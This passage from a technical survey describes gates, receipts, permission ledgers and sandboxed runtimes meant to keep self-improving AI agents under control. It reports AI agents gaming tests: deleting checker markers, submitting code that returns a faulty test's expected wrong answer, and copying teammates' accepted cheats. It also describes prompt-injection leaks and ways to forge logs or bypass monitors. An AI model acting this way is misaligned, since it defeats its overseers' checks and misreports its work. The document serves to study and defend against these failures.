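The remedy keeps the agent's tests but adds a hidden one. The gate plays the candidate and the incumbent on games that the agent can't inspect, and returns only "accept" or "reject". If the candidate is clearly worse, the system restores both the old program and the old tests. In Breakout, adding the hidden test raised the average score of each of the six models tested, including from 7.4 to 15.2 for GPT-5.5 and from 7.9 to 30.0 for Google's Gemini 3 Flash. With the same rollback but a gate that used the agents' own tests, these two models scored only 7.2 and 13.4.

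Keeping the hidden scores secret seems to help too. When the agents could see them, GPT-5.5's program averaged 8.3. But each average covers only three runs, and the runs varied widely, so the size of these effects is uncertain. The rule also allows a small loss compared with the incumbent, so repeated losses could add up, as in bio-creep.

### A fixed checker around a changing agent

When the task is to prove theorems, the gate can check the answers themselves. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution*, built agents that write proofs in Lean and may rewrite their own prompts, tools and working methods. Everything that determines the score sits in a fixed runtime outside the part that the agents can edit. Six protections stop an agent from faking a proof:

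- The runtime ignores the agent's own report and checks the original theorem together with the submitted proof.
- It rejects proofs that contain top-level Lean commands, which could replace the theorem with an easier one.
- It counts an intermediate result as proved only after Lean has verified it.
- It protects its own files, and records and undoes or rejects any attempt to change them.
- It runs the agent's code in a separate process, on a copy of the agent's files.
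- It rejects `sorry` and `admit`, the words that Lean accepts as placeholders for a missing proof.

An agent would gain nothing here by deleting its own log entries, as agent 114 did, because its score depends only on whether its proofs pass. The ban on top-level commands should also block new data definitions, such as the one that the invalid Collatz proof of July 2026 relied on.

The checker stays fixed, but the benchmark gets harder. It starts with 76 problems, ranging from one-step exercises to university competition problems, and the first agent could solve 28 of them. After each generation, if the best agent solves more than 30% of the current problems, the system retires up to six problems that every agent in that generation solved. It replaces each retired problem with another from the same level, or with a harder one if the best agent solves at least 70% of the problems at that level.

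Scores on different versions of the benchmark aren't directly comparable, so the system runs the best agent on both. If that agent solves 40% of the old version and 32% of the new one, the system multiplies later scores by 0.40/0.32 = 1.25. An agent that solves 36% of the new version then gets a score of 0.45. The system multiplies these factors together across generations, so any errors in them compound. Over the whole run, the combined factor grew to 3.17.

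Li and colleagues measured progress on a separate set of 244 competition problems. The first agent solved 12.7% of them. After 15 generations, the best agent from the run with the changing benchmark solved 45.1%, while the best from a run with a fixed benchmark solved 32.0%. Most of the successful changes were modest, such as checking that a lemma exists before using it and repairing a failed proof using Lean's error messages.

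The comparison is weak evidence that changing the benchmark helps. Li and colleagues did only one run of each kind, and they tested nine agents from the first run on the 244 problems but only two from the second, which gave the first more chances of a high score. One of the nine, from generation 2, solved 38.9% of the problems, though the benchmark had hardly changed by then. Another, from generation 9, solved only 11.9%, less than the initial agent.

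That drop is possible because the guarantee covers each proof, not each agent. Every problem counted as solved has a proof that Lean accepts, but the choice between agents still depends on a benchmark score. The gate also can't produce good ideas. Goedel-Architect, a system designed by people, solves 99.2% of the same kind of problems, though with a different language model.

### An evaluator that changes at checkpoints

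Many tasks have no equivalent of Lean. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Grades the Grader?*, point out that self-improvement loops assume a reliable metric already exists, and they let the metrics evolve along with the agent's skills. The Red Queen Gödel Machine does something similar with its evaluators, which are themselves AI agents. One evaluator reviews scientific papers, for example, while other agents learn to write them. The search alternates between two phases:

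1. Between checkpoints, one frozen evaluator judges all the agents that depend on it. The system meanwhile develops rival evaluators.
2. At a checkpoint, the incumbent evaluator and its rivals judge a fixed set of examples with trusted answers, such as papers that a conference accepted or rejected. The one with the best score takes over, and the incumbent stays if there is a tie.

To be cautious, the score uses the lower end of a range of plausible values for an evaluator's true accuracy. An evaluator that gets 8 out of 10 examples right scores about 0.53, while one that gets 80 out of 100 right scores more than 0.7 because there is more evidence of its accuracy.

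The evaluator with the highest cautious score may still be worse than the one it replaces. Iacob and colleagues prove that if every estimate is within η of the truth, the new evaluator is at most 2η worse than the old one. If η is 0.03, a replacement could lose up to six percentage points of accuracy. The Two-Gate rule avoids such losses by requiring a lead of more than twice the possible error. If the system instead scores every evaluator on the complete set of trusted examples, accuracy on that set rises with each replacement, but accuracy on new examples may not.

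After a replacement, the system deletes every score that depended on the old evaluator. In a control run that kept the old scores, a new evaluator barely changed the ranking of the agents. Rescoring costs money, so the checkpoints get further apart, for example after 100, 200, 400 and 800 evaluations. With this doubling, rescoring adds at most about twice the original number of evaluations.

The table compares the best agents with those from a similar search whose evaluator never changed.

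| Task | Fixed evaluator | Changing evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE, tasks passed at low reasoning effort | 75.0% | 82.1% |
| Polyglot, tasks passed | 69.9% | 71.7% |
| Papers accepted by a panel of AI reviewers | 21.8% | 40.5% |
| Olympiad proofs, average grade out of 7 | 3.73 | 4.33 |

For coding, the ordinary tests remained in place, and the evaluator that changed was an extra code reviewer. The reported DeepSWE pass rates all correspond to whole numbers of successes out of 112. If each agent made 112 attempts, the two coding agents differ by eight successes, which could be due to chance.

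The gain in paper writing is larger, and most of it remained when both searches cost about the same (38.8% of papers accepted). But one of the four reviewers came from the Red Queen search itself, and the strictest reviewer accepted only 5% of the papers, up from 1%. All four reviewers were AI systems, so these results don't show that human readers would prefer the new papers.

The system needed about four times as much search to reach its proof-writing result as the fixed-evaluator agent did. Without the system's own grader on the panel, its average score falls to 4.03, about the same as the 4.08 of a human-designed prover.

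Iacob and colleagues also used replacement to correct a bias. The reviewer from the fixed search accepted AI-written papers 1.42 to 1.91 times as often as human ones. At a checkpoint, the system collected the AI-written papers that the outgoing reviewer had accepted, and then rewarded new reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted both kinds at similar rates and still judged 80% of the trusted examples correctly. However, the system gave the same reward for rejecting a good AI-written paper as for rejecting a bad one, and equal acceptance rates are fair only if the two sets of papers are equally good.

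Milawa's SWITCH command required a proof about everything the new checker would ever accept, whereas here the evidence is a sample of past cases. The agents then search for whatever the new evaluator rates highly, which may look quite unlike those cases. In a plainer account of the project, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues acknowledge that the trusted examples, which keep the evaluator from drifting, also limit it to what those examples can measure.

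### How one accepted cheat leads to others

The proposer's habits don't affect safety when the gate is sound, but they matter once the gate makes mistakes, and those mistakes can also change the habits. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with more than 20,000 AI agents.

The agents worked on programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. An agent could submit correct code anyway, report the faulty test, or cheat by writing code that returned the expected wrong answer. The instructions forbade cheating. An automatic check labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. In most experiments, the agents could read a record of their teammates' submissions.

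One accepted cheat in that record raised the share of agents that cheated from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1, and from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna, a more recent OpenAI model. Suppose GPT-4.1 is the proposer and the gate lets through 5% of cheats. At first, about 0.45% of its proposals would be cheats that get through, rising to about 4.3% once the record contains an accepted cheat. A faulty test is worse, because it accepts the same cheat every time. An error budget doesn't help, since it only covers errors due to chance.

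Rejecting a cheat did not always stop later agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw those cheats in the record went on to cheat. The record had shown them working code that passed the test. But labels did have an effect, as copying fell from 96% to 68% when a note said that an audit had reversed an acceptance.

The effect carried over to new problems within the same conversation. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem that had an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had seen no earlier work. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. This suggests clearing the proposer's context between attempts removes most of the carry-over.

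Cheating also spread without any labels. Vaid placed one cheater in networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the code of six neighbours. The share that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. It was 44% among agents with a cheating neighbour and 2% among the rest. Warnings from honest agents held the overall share to 12%. In smaller teams, 82% of agents still copied a cheat after a warning if the system had accepted the cheat, compared with 20% if the cheat had no label.

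The models differed a great deal. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The experiments used models with fixed weights on a single kind of task, so they don't show what happens when a system trains on its accepted work or builds it into its own code. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, an admitted agent passes its code on to its children, so they would inherit a cheat without having to copy it themselves.

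Vaid recommends labelling work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and letting honest agents raise objections before then. Removing rejected cheats from the shared record might also help, but Vaid did not test this.

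## What a receipt proves, and what it does not

Months after a change goes live, people may need to confirm that it is the version the gate checked. They can do this using the hashes in the receipt. A *hash* is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. Changing a single character of the file gives a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make another file with the same hash.

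For the sorting routine, a useful receipt would have these fields:

| Field | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Hash of the candidate | Someone could install a version that the gate never tested |
| Hash of the incumbent | A gain over an old version could pass for a gain over the current one |
| Versions of the gate, the tests and the data | Nobody could repeat the check |
| Scores and decision | Nobody could see how close the decision was |
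| Error budget spent | Failed attempts could go uncounted |
| Hash of the previous receipt | Someone could delete or reorder receipts unnoticed |

The candidate's hash must cover everything that affects its behaviour, and an AI agent's behaviour depends on more than its code. In *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, Zhu and Wang (2026) describe each version of an agent by eight items, including its code, its choice of language model, its memory policy, its skills and the settings that enforce its limits.

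One hash should also cover all the fields together, or someone could attach a genuine test result to a different candidate. *Actions with Receipts* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar attack on receipts that link each claim in an AI agent's answer to the passage it cites and to the log of steps that produced it. The attack moved claims between otherwise valid records. A system that stored citations and logs separately under a shared run number detected 23% of these swaps, while one that used a joint hash detected 99%.

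### Linking the receipts

Suppose the gate has tested three candidates and has a lifetime error budget of 5%, reserving a share before each test as the Statistical Gödel Machine does. Writing H for the hash function, the three receipts have these hashes:

- h₁ = H(candidate A, rejected, 2.5% spent, no earlier receipt)
- h₂ = H(candidate B, rejected, 0.83% spent, h₁)
- h₃ = H(candidate C, accepted, 0.42% spent, h₂)

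If someone changes A's result to "accepted", the first receipt no longer has the hash h₁. The second receipt still contains h₁, so the hashes don't match. If someone deletes B's receipt, the third receipt points to one that no longer exists.

The chain doesn't protect against someone who can rewrite all of it. They could remove B, adjust the link and the spending in C's receipt to match, and compute a new final hash. The chain would then be consistent but show only two attempts, so the gate would give the next test 0.42% instead of 0.25%. To detect this, someone outside the system has to keep a copy of h₃, called an *anchor*, which won't match the forged chain's final hash.

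Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, tried such attacks on a log of 10,000 simulated agent actions, at ten positions each. A chain alone revealed edits and deletions at nine of the ten positions but missed them at the last entry, which has no later entry to expose the change. It also missed all ten forks, in which someone continues the log from an earlier point with different entries. With an outside anchor, the system detected every attack. These results follow from how hashes work, so the experiment mostly confirms that the program works as designed.

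The anchor can be a public log, a timestamping service or a blockchain. A blockchain is useful when the parties to a dispute haven't agreed on whom to trust. Bindschaedler and colleagues put its cost at about $2.30 per 100,000 entries, with one hash published for every hundred entries. For an organisation's own audits, storage that nobody can overwrite is enough. An anchor doesn't protect entries written after it, so a gate that makes only a few decisions a day might as well publish a hash after each one.

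### Attempts that leave no receipt

An intact chain doesn't show that the gate recorded everything. An operator could run twenty tests and write a receipt only for the one the candidate passed, and the chain and its anchor would still be valid.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) proves that signing or anchoring a log cannot show that the log is complete. A system that followed the rules can leave the same log as one that also did something forbidden and didn't record it. An auditor who reads only the log must reach the same verdict in both cases, and so cannot confirm that the system followed the rules.

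The remedy is a second record that the system can't write to. In a worked example by Zhao and colleagues, an agent's signed and chained log lists three emails with attachments, but the company's mail server shows four. They also cite an experiment from *Hearsay* (2026), in which a chained log kept by the software that ran the agent revealed none of 28 omissions and fabrications, while an outside log revealed all 28. *Hearsay* also examined sixteen frameworks for running agents, and in all of them only the software that ran the agent wrote the record.

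A gate could use two outside records: the log of every request to the server that supplies fresh test data, and the installer's log of every version it installs. A data request without a matching receipt would reveal an uncounted attempt, and an installed version without one would reveal a bypass. One such installation is enough to disprove the claim that every version passed the gate, but confirming the claim requires a record that covers every installation.

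### A valid receipt for a bad test

Even a complete and unaltered record can be misleading. Hu and colleagues took 16 valid receipts and altered each in ten ways. Nine of the alterations damaged the structure, for example by changing a quotation or reordering the steps, and the verifier rejected all 144 resulting receipts. The tenth left the structure intact but used a claim that the cited passage didn't support, and all 16 of these receipts passed.

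The verifier accepted a claim as supported if at least half of the claim's words appeared in the passage. By that rule, the passage "the routine is slower on long lists" supports the claim "the routine is faster on long lists", because six of the claim's seven words match. Hu and colleagues knew the rule was weak and chose claims that would get past it, so the 16 acceptances show that such failures are possible but don't measure how common they are.

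In a larger test, human judges decided whether the cited passage supported the claim in each of 384 cases. Receipts were valid for 99% of the supported claims but also for 94% of the unsupported ones, so a valid receipt was almost no evidence that the source supported the claim. A stricter rule, which also compared numbers, names, dates and opposites, accepted only 7% of the unsupported claims but rejected about 15% of the supported ones.

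A gate's receipt can accurately record the result of a flawed test, and hashing that result does not improve the test. For example, Agent 114 in the Darwin Gödel Machine got a perfect score by deleting the markers that its checker looked for. A receipt for that check could still have correctly recorded the code, the test version and the score the checker gave.

The receipt does help once someone discovers the fault. The field for the test version identifies every candidate that the faulty test accepted, and the incumbent hashes show which later versions replaced those candidates. This assumes that the recording software is trustworthy. Hu and colleagues compute their hashes after the agent has answered, so a false observation that enters the log before then also gets a valid receipt.

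### Antahkarana

A receipt records a decision but can't stop a program from acting without one. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (Soni, 2026) describes Antahkarana, a runtime for AI agents that also requires permission in advance. When an agent proposes an action, a scoring program estimates the risk and a component called the control ring decides whether to allow it. If it allows the action, the ring issues a *capability token*, a signed permission that is valid once and only for that action. The parts of the system that carry out actions will not act without this token.

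Soni writes the acceptance tests for each new feature before the feature itself, and every release must also pass all the earlier tests. The proposer therefore can't choose tests to suit its change. The suite grew from 122 to 563 tests over six releases, while the basic rules about actions stayed the same.

The system can propose changes to its own policy, but only in a format that cannot express a change to the gate. The gate itself checks whether a change tightens or loosens the policy, and rejects any proposal whose predicted effect doesn't match the measured one. A tightening is adopted automatically if it passes the tests, while a loosening always needs a person's approval. In one demonstration, the system lowered its threshold for notifying someone from a risk score of 0.80 to 0.59, which counts as a tightening because more actions now trigger a notice.

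Tightening a policy many times in a row could leave an agent unable to do much. The gate partly protects against this by replaying past cases to check whether a stricter policy catches more problems without raising more false alarms. This works only if the past cases include the ordinary work that it might block.

To check the token system, Soni wrote a small model of it, covering verdicts, tokens, actions and a supervisor who can stop the agent. A program then listed all 291 states that the model can reach and confirmed three rules in every one:

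- No action happens without a valid token for that action.
- No action happens after the supervisor's order to stop has taken effect.
- No token works twice.

A checker with a bug might report success whatever it was given, so Soni also runs it on three deliberately broken models, each allowing one of the violations. The checker found an action without a token in 4 steps, an action after a stop order in 8, and a reused token in 5. These runs are part of the test suite, so the suite fails if a later change makes the checker miss any of these violations.

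The check covers only a small model. A larger one, with more agents or a longer run, could have a faulty state that the small one lacks. The scoring program is also outside the model. If that program rates a dangerous action as safe, the ring issues a valid token and the agent goes ahead without breaking any of the three rules.

The real code may also behave differently from the model. To look for differences, Soni compares records of runs with what the model allows. The model accepted a million synthetic records of legal behaviour and rejected one hand-written record of a bypass. The million acceptances show that the model isn't too strict, but they are little evidence of whether the real code could produce an illegal run, because all of those records were legal.

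A later release lets the system improve its abilities as well as its policy. The gate adopts a change only if it raises accuracy on independently verified answers, regardless of the model's confidence. In a run on real hardware, a small model raised its accuracy on held-out questions from 20% to 70% by adopting a strategy it had proposed. The gate rejected two other candidates, one that raised the model's confidence but not its accuracy and one that lowered its accuracy.

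That is a large gain, but it comes from one run. The two rejections are also weak evidence, since any rule that requires higher verified accuracy would reject both candidates. A harder case would be a candidate that scores higher on the test questions but does worse on others.

### Permissions after copying and rollback

Rolling a system back to an earlier state can make a single-use approval usable again. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) rolled an agent back to just before it had used a one-time approval. A service that kept no record of used approvals accepted it again in both trials, while a service that kept a record rejected it. The record of used approvals therefore has to be stored where a rollback doesn't affect it.

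Copying causes a similar problem. Suppose an agent with a spending limit of 100 units produces two improved versions of itself, and both inherit the full limit. A gate that checks them separately finds no violation because each stays within the original limit, but together they can spend 200 units.

Zhu and Wang keep all permissions in an outside ledger, which the agents can't edit and which must approve every protected action. It handles changes to the agents as follows:

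- Replacement: the ledger retires the old version and activates the new one in a single step. When the experimenters interrupted this step at 16 different points, exactly one version was active after every restart.
- Copying: the copies divide what is left. If the original has spent 25 of its 100 units, they share 75.
- Revocation: withdrawing an agent's permission also withdraws it from all descendants that depend on it. A descendant that was offline at the time finds out when it next asks to act.
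- Rollback: the old code comes back as a new version, with a new serial number, and needs new approval.

The serial number matters because restored code has the same hash as before, so a permission tied only to that hash would become valid again even if someone had revoked it. Usage also carries over from one version to the next, and rolling back doesn't reset it. In one test, a version used 90 of its 100 units, and its successor could use only the remaining 10. An error budget must carry over too, or a system could stop its failed attempts from counting by restoring an earlier state.

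Zhu and Wang compared the ledger with simpler rules on 32 test cases of their own. The ledger gave the right answer in all 32. A rule that checked each new version only against its parent's limits was right in 29. It missed the copied permission and two cases in which a version relied on an ancestor's permission that was no longer valid.

A separate program, which shares no code with the ledger, then checked the ledger's records. It replays the events in order to work out which versions were active, what each was allowed to do and how much each had spent, rather than relying on the recorded totals. It accepted all 64 genuine records, two for each test case. Zhu and Wang also made 28 false records, for instance by letting a retired version act, and recomputed the hashes so that the chains were intact. The checker rejected all 28, although a check of the hashes alone would have passed them.

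A list of the correct outcomes for the 32 cases helped the checker, but a live system has no such list. A false history that breaks none of the rules could also get past the checker, so replaying the record doesn't remove the need for an outside anchor. The prototype doesn't verify who is sending it requests, which a real ledger would have to do.

Zhu and Wang also tried the ledger with the public code of the Darwin Gödel Machine. They used its editing tool to make one change, started the new agent and had the ledger transfer the permission. The ledger then refused a request from the old agent. They did not run the evolutionary search, which often goes back to old agents in its archive. Under the ledger's rules, an old agent brought back this way would need new approval before taking any protected action.

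## Amazon's L3M: new tools without new permissions

Zhu and Wang's ledger checks an agent's protected actions as they happen. Amazon's runtime L3M, short for "Lean + Large Language Models", also checks the tools that an agent writes for itself before the agent can use them (Eisenach, George and colleagues, *L3M*, 2026). These tools are written in Lean, as is L3M's *harness*, the software that turns a model's requests into actions.

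Every agent has a *grant*, a record of what it may do, such as which directories it may change and which websites it may reach. A human writes the first agent's grant. A tool that an agent writes can use the permissions in that agent's grant but can't add to them.

### From a repeated task to a new tool

Suppose an agent often has to collect the TODO comments in a project's source code. If the model opens every file itself, each one costs model calls and takes up space in its context. The agent can instead write a short Lean program that does the searching, and save it as `todos.lean`. The next time the agent starts, the harness puts the file through three checks:

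1. Shape. The file must consist of a single expression, without tactics, which are small programs that run while Lean builds a proof. The harness checks this before Lean starts to interpret the file, a stage called *elaboration*, because elaboration can itself run code from the file.
2. Types. Lean type-checks the expression, and the harness confirms that everything it uses is safe. New axioms, unsafe code and home-made permissions all lead to rejection.
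3. Permissions. The harness compares the permissions that the program declares with those the agent holds.

If the file passes, the agent gains a tool called `Program_todos`, which searches all the files without calling the model. The model then only has to read the resulting list.

The type check can enforce permissions because an agent's program has no direct access to the operating system. The harness supplies it with operations in eleven groups, such as reading files, changing files and fetching web pages. The program must list the groups it uses in its type, and it cannot use operations from any other group. The TODO collector lists only file reading, so the type check would fail if its code also tried to fetch a web page. A person can therefore tell, without reading a tool's code, what kinds of action it can take.

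An ordinary type check thus replaces the separate proof in proof-carrying code. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) applies the same idea to agents that write Haskell. If the required type is simply an integer, the agent's program can calculate one but can't access files or the network.

### Tokens and sandboxing

*Tokens*, not the list of groups, determine which files a program can read and which websites it can reach. The harness creates them from the grant when the agent starts. The file token contains the agent's directories, and the network token contains the websites it may contact. Every operation that affects the outside world needs the matching token. Only the module that defines a kind of token can create one, and a checker that runs in every build rejects code that tries to create one elsewhere. An agent without network access has no network token, so the harness doesn't show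 the model the tools that need one.

The component that makes the actual system call, the *provider*, checks the token again on each call. The limits differ by resource:

- Files. A program can't express a path that climbs out of the agent's directories, such as `../../.ssh/authorized_keys`. Eisenach and colleagues proved this, but the proof covers only the text of the path. A symbolic link is a file that points to another location, so a harmless-looking path could still lead outside. The provider looks for such links at run time and refuses to follow them.
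- Processes. An agent with permission to run shell commands does so in a sandbox that has no network connection and stops each command after a time limit. Tools that agents write can't run shell commands at all.
- Network. The web-fetching tool compares each address with the token's list before sending a request.

Tools can also start other agents, but each new agent's grant must lie within the grant of the agent that starts it. As in Zhu and Wang's ledger, an agent can't multiply its limit on model calls by creating other agents, because it lends them calls from its own budget. The proof for budgets covers one round of lending, not a whole run with later loans and repayments.

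Eisenach and colleagues assume that an attacker can take over the model completely, for example through instructions hidden in a web page. The model can then do anything its grant allows, which can include leaking secrets. For example, an agent that is allowed to read a password and publish files can copy the password into a file and publish it.

Other systems address this by tracking the data as well. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) starts from the same rule about new tools but checks permissions only at run time. It also labels data by sensitivity and checks each destination before anything leaves. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses Scala's types instead. Secret files arrive in a wrapper that allows only computations with no outside effects, so an agent can have a secret report summarised but can't send it anywhere. In 131 trials with each of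 two models, no secrets reached the agents' output. Without the wrapper, one model leaked secrets in 2 trials and the other in 11.

### What the theorem covers

One of L3M's headline guarantees is that self-extension adds no authority. The theorem behind it, `sealUsed_admits_only_safe`, is narrower. It guarantees only that the harness admits every constant (any named function or definition) that an admitted program refers to directly. If the TODO collector refers to a function that reads a file, the theorem guarantees that the function is allowed, but not that it works as intended.

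The conclusion that the tool can't exceed its permissions also depends on parts of the trusted base that the theorem doesn't cover. Lean has to elaborate the file safely, and no theorem rules out a malicious file that affects the computer while it loads. The providers have to enforce the tokens correctly, which includes checking for symbolic links at run time. Eisenach and colleagues support both assumptions with arguments and tests.

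Lean's proof kernel is in the trusted base too. The described version of L3M uses Lean 4.32.0, which predates the fix for the bug behind the false Collatz proof. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) records another soundness bug, which a malicious program could exploit if it ran in the same process as the kernel. The shape check should keep agents from using either bug, because a single expression without tactics can't define a new data type or run such a program. The theorems about L3M itself still rest on a kernel with both bugs, although an honest author is unlikely to have triggered either by accident.

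Even if every part works, the gate guarantees only that no tool exceeds the agent's grant, which is the property P in the induction. It doesn't compare a new tool with the method it replaces, so a TODO collector that skipped half the files or ran more slowly than the old method would still pass all three checks.

### Which actions need review

A tool can also do harm within its permissions, for instance by overwriting good files. By default, L3M requires review of an action only if the harness cannot undo it and no token limits its reach.

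| Action | Can the harness undo it? | Does a token limit it? | Reviewed by default? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a file in the agent's directories | Yes | Yes | No |
| Publish commits to an approved repository | No | Yes | No |
| Fetch a page from an approved website | No | Yes | No |
| Run a shell command in the sandbox | No | No | Yes |
| Run a query on a remote database | No | No | Yes |

Before a tool changes a file, the harness saves a copy of the old contents. Eisenach and colleagues proved that restoring that copy brings back exactly what was there, assuming Git, the version-control system that stores it, returns what it was given. The copy lasts only until Git's routine clean-up deletes it. Nobody can recall a published commit, but a human has already approved its destination. Some uses of an approved destination are still unsafe, as the leaked password shows.

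Human review is kept to a minimum because people review badly when they have to do it constantly. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the permission requests they see. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, one request in each session was for a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users.

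In L3M, a second model reviews the action first. It reads the proposed call and the agent's reason for it, judges whether the call is safe, and may suggest an alternative. If an agent proposes a shell command to search for TODO comments, the reviewer might suggest the built-in search tool, which needs no review. The agent can accept the suggestion, withdraw the call or defend it. A human decides only if the two models still disagree.

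### Separating the author from the approver

Review would be pointless if an agent could approve its own actions, so L3M follows the old security principle of *separation of duties*, under which the party that writes an effect may not also authorise it. For example, an agent can edit a Makefile (a file of build commands), but only a human can approve it for use. The approval records a hash of the Makefile and the scripts it calls, so any later edit to these files cancels the approval.

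The same principle can limit leaks. An agent that knows a company's private code could reveal it through web searches. Eisenach and colleagues suggest giving that agent no network access and having it send questions to a second agent, which can search the web but can't see the code. If everything the first agent sends fits into one message with a fixed length of k bytes, the second agent can reveal at most 8k bits about the code (800 bits for a 100-byte message), however many searches it makes. The bound fails if the first agent can signal in other ways, such as by timing its messages. L3M supports this arrangement but doesn't require it.

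### The cost on Terminal-Bench

Eisenach and colleagues used Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of software tasks that agents carry out from a command line, to measure how these restrictions affect performance. They chose 37 tasks that suited their set-up and that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had typically finished within an hour. According to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0*, the full benchmark has 66 tasks and allows eight hours for each. Eisenach and colleagues set a limit of 75 minutes, with three attempts per task, and ran every system on the same model, Claude Opus 5. In the table, a task counts as "solved" if at least one of the three attempts succeeded, and the last two columns are averages over successful attempts.

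| System | Tasks solved | Model calls | Tokens in millions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, no permission checks | 59.5% | 53.0 | 4.43 |
| L3M with a shell, no review | 41.7% | 53.2 | 7.70 |
| L3M with a shell and review, disputed calls rejected | 43.2% | 107.3 | 12.81 |
| L3M with a shell and review, disputed calls approved | 40.5% | 100.9 | 12.10 |
| L3M with no shell | 27.0% | 53.3 | 7.74 |
| L3M with no shell and no agent-written tools | 24.3% | 41.5 | 6.17 |

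Without a shell, the agent had only tools that were reversible or limited by a token, so it never needed review. It solved about two-thirds as many tasks as the same system with a shell. The gap was wider for individual attempts, of which 18 succeeded without a shell and 34 with one.

The tools that agents wrote for themselves made little difference. The gain from 24.3% to 27.0% is one task out of 37. Five of the 18 successful attempts used such a tool. There is also no sign that the tools saved model calls, although the averages with and without them come from different sets of successful attempts. Eisenach and colleagues had not adjusted the agents' instructions to encourage them to use the tools.

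L3M also did worse than Claude Code with a shell. Some of that gap may come from L3M's sandbox, since Claude Code's shell could reach the network. Eisenach and colleagues also point out that they had not yet tuned L3M for performance. The results of Odersky and colleagues suggest that typed permissions need not reduce performance much. Their agents did 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points better than agents with ordinary tools on customer-service tasks, and 1.7 points worse on coding tasks. But their agents could still run approved outside programs, which the type system doesn't control once they start.

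Review roughly doubled the number of model calls without clearly changing the success rate. The reviewer judged about two-thirds of shell commands safe on first review. Agents switched to an unreviewed tool for about 6% of commands and withdrew another 2%. They defended most of the rest, and the reviewer then reversed its judgment about nine times in ten. Only 2.4% of commands ended in a disagreement that a human would have had to settle.

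This would save people a lot of work, but the benchmark measures only whether the agent completes the task. It doesn't show how many dangerous commands the review would stop, or whether the reviewer had good grounds for reversing its decisions. The reviewer was also an older, cheaper model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and a stronger agent might be able to persuade it.

### A ceiling that the agent can't raise

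An agent can change a great deal while its permission stays the same. In *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) propose that a user set two limits when giving permission. The *effect ceiling* is the largest set of effects the permission can ever cover. The *transition envelope* lists the kinds of change to the agent that leave the permission in force. For example, if the envelope allows a coding agent to add local tools but not to switch to another company's model, such a switch suspends the permission, even if all the agent's actions would stay within the ceiling.

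The agent's active permissions can vary below the ceiling. They can shrink at any time, and they can grow if the agent meets agreed conditions, such as a good record on tests. If B is the ceiling, the permissions in force are

active permissions = proposed permissions ∩ B

Suppose B allows an agent to edit code, run tests and publish to a trial branch, but the agent currently has permission only to edit and test. After a run of successes, it proposes adding permission to publish to the trial branch and release to customers. Intersecting the proposal with B keeps the permission to publish to the trial branch and removes the permission to release to customers, however good the agent's record is.

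Zhang and Zhang prove that no change to the agent can take its effects beyond the ceiling. The argument is a chain of inclusions:

actual effects ⊆ effects the monitor approved ⊆ active permissions ⊆ B

If the agent can produce the qualifying evidence itself, the only security guarantee is B, because a compromised agent could produce whatever evidence it needs to reach the ceiling. A tighter guarantee requires outside evidence, such as an independent evaluation or a person's signature.

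The first inclusion fails if the monitor, which approves the actions, misses a relevant change. In Zhang and Zhang's example, the harness loads a network tool without notifying the monitor. The monitor then approves what looks like a local test run, and the test sends its output over the network. Zhang and Zhang have not measured how often such failures happen in practice. They also offer no general method for choosing the ceiling B, which has to be low enough to protect against harm without constantly interrupting useful work.

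The proof also assumes that the agent can't alter the monitor, its record of permissions or its log. Zhang and Zhang therefore argue that any change to the monitor, the log or the rollback mechanism must go through a higher authority, outside the agent's current permissions. Such a change can be dangerous even if it adds no new effects. For example, L3M leaves file edits unreviewed because the harness saves the old contents first. If an agent could switch off the saving, it could make the same edits with the same permissions, but nobody could undo them.

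L3M largely meets this condition, since only the harness writes the logs and the undo records, and no agent can widen its own grant. The exception is a permission called `wild`, which includes a shell outside the sandbox. An agent with that shell could edit its own grant, and the review would be the only safeguard.

Agents working on L3M's own source code are a harder case. The build fails if a change breaks a proved theorem, but it succeeds if the change replaces that theorem with a weaker one. Eisenach and colleagues conclude that the specification and the evaluation criteria must belong to a separate grant, which the agent making the improvements doesn't hold.

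## Trying a change in shadow before it goes live

L3M's checks would accept a TODO collector that skipped half the files, because they cover only what a tool may access. To find out how well a candidate works, someone has to run it. There are four common ways to run it, each closer to real use than the last.

| Stage | What the candidate works on | What it can reveal | What harm it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
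| Replay | Recorded inputs | Errors on the kinds of case that have come up before | None, if it can't reach live systems |
| Shadow run | Live inputs, with its answers discarded | Errors, speed and cost on current traffic | Extra computing cost, and damage through any tool it can use |
| Small release | A few percent of real traffic | How users and other systems respond | Bad results for those users |
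| Full release | All traffic | Rare failures and effects of scale | Bad results for everyone until rollback |

### Replaying old conversations

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested replay on OpenAI's chat models. They took conversations that users had held with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. An automatic grader counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, giving forecasts that the researchers could compare with the real rates after release.

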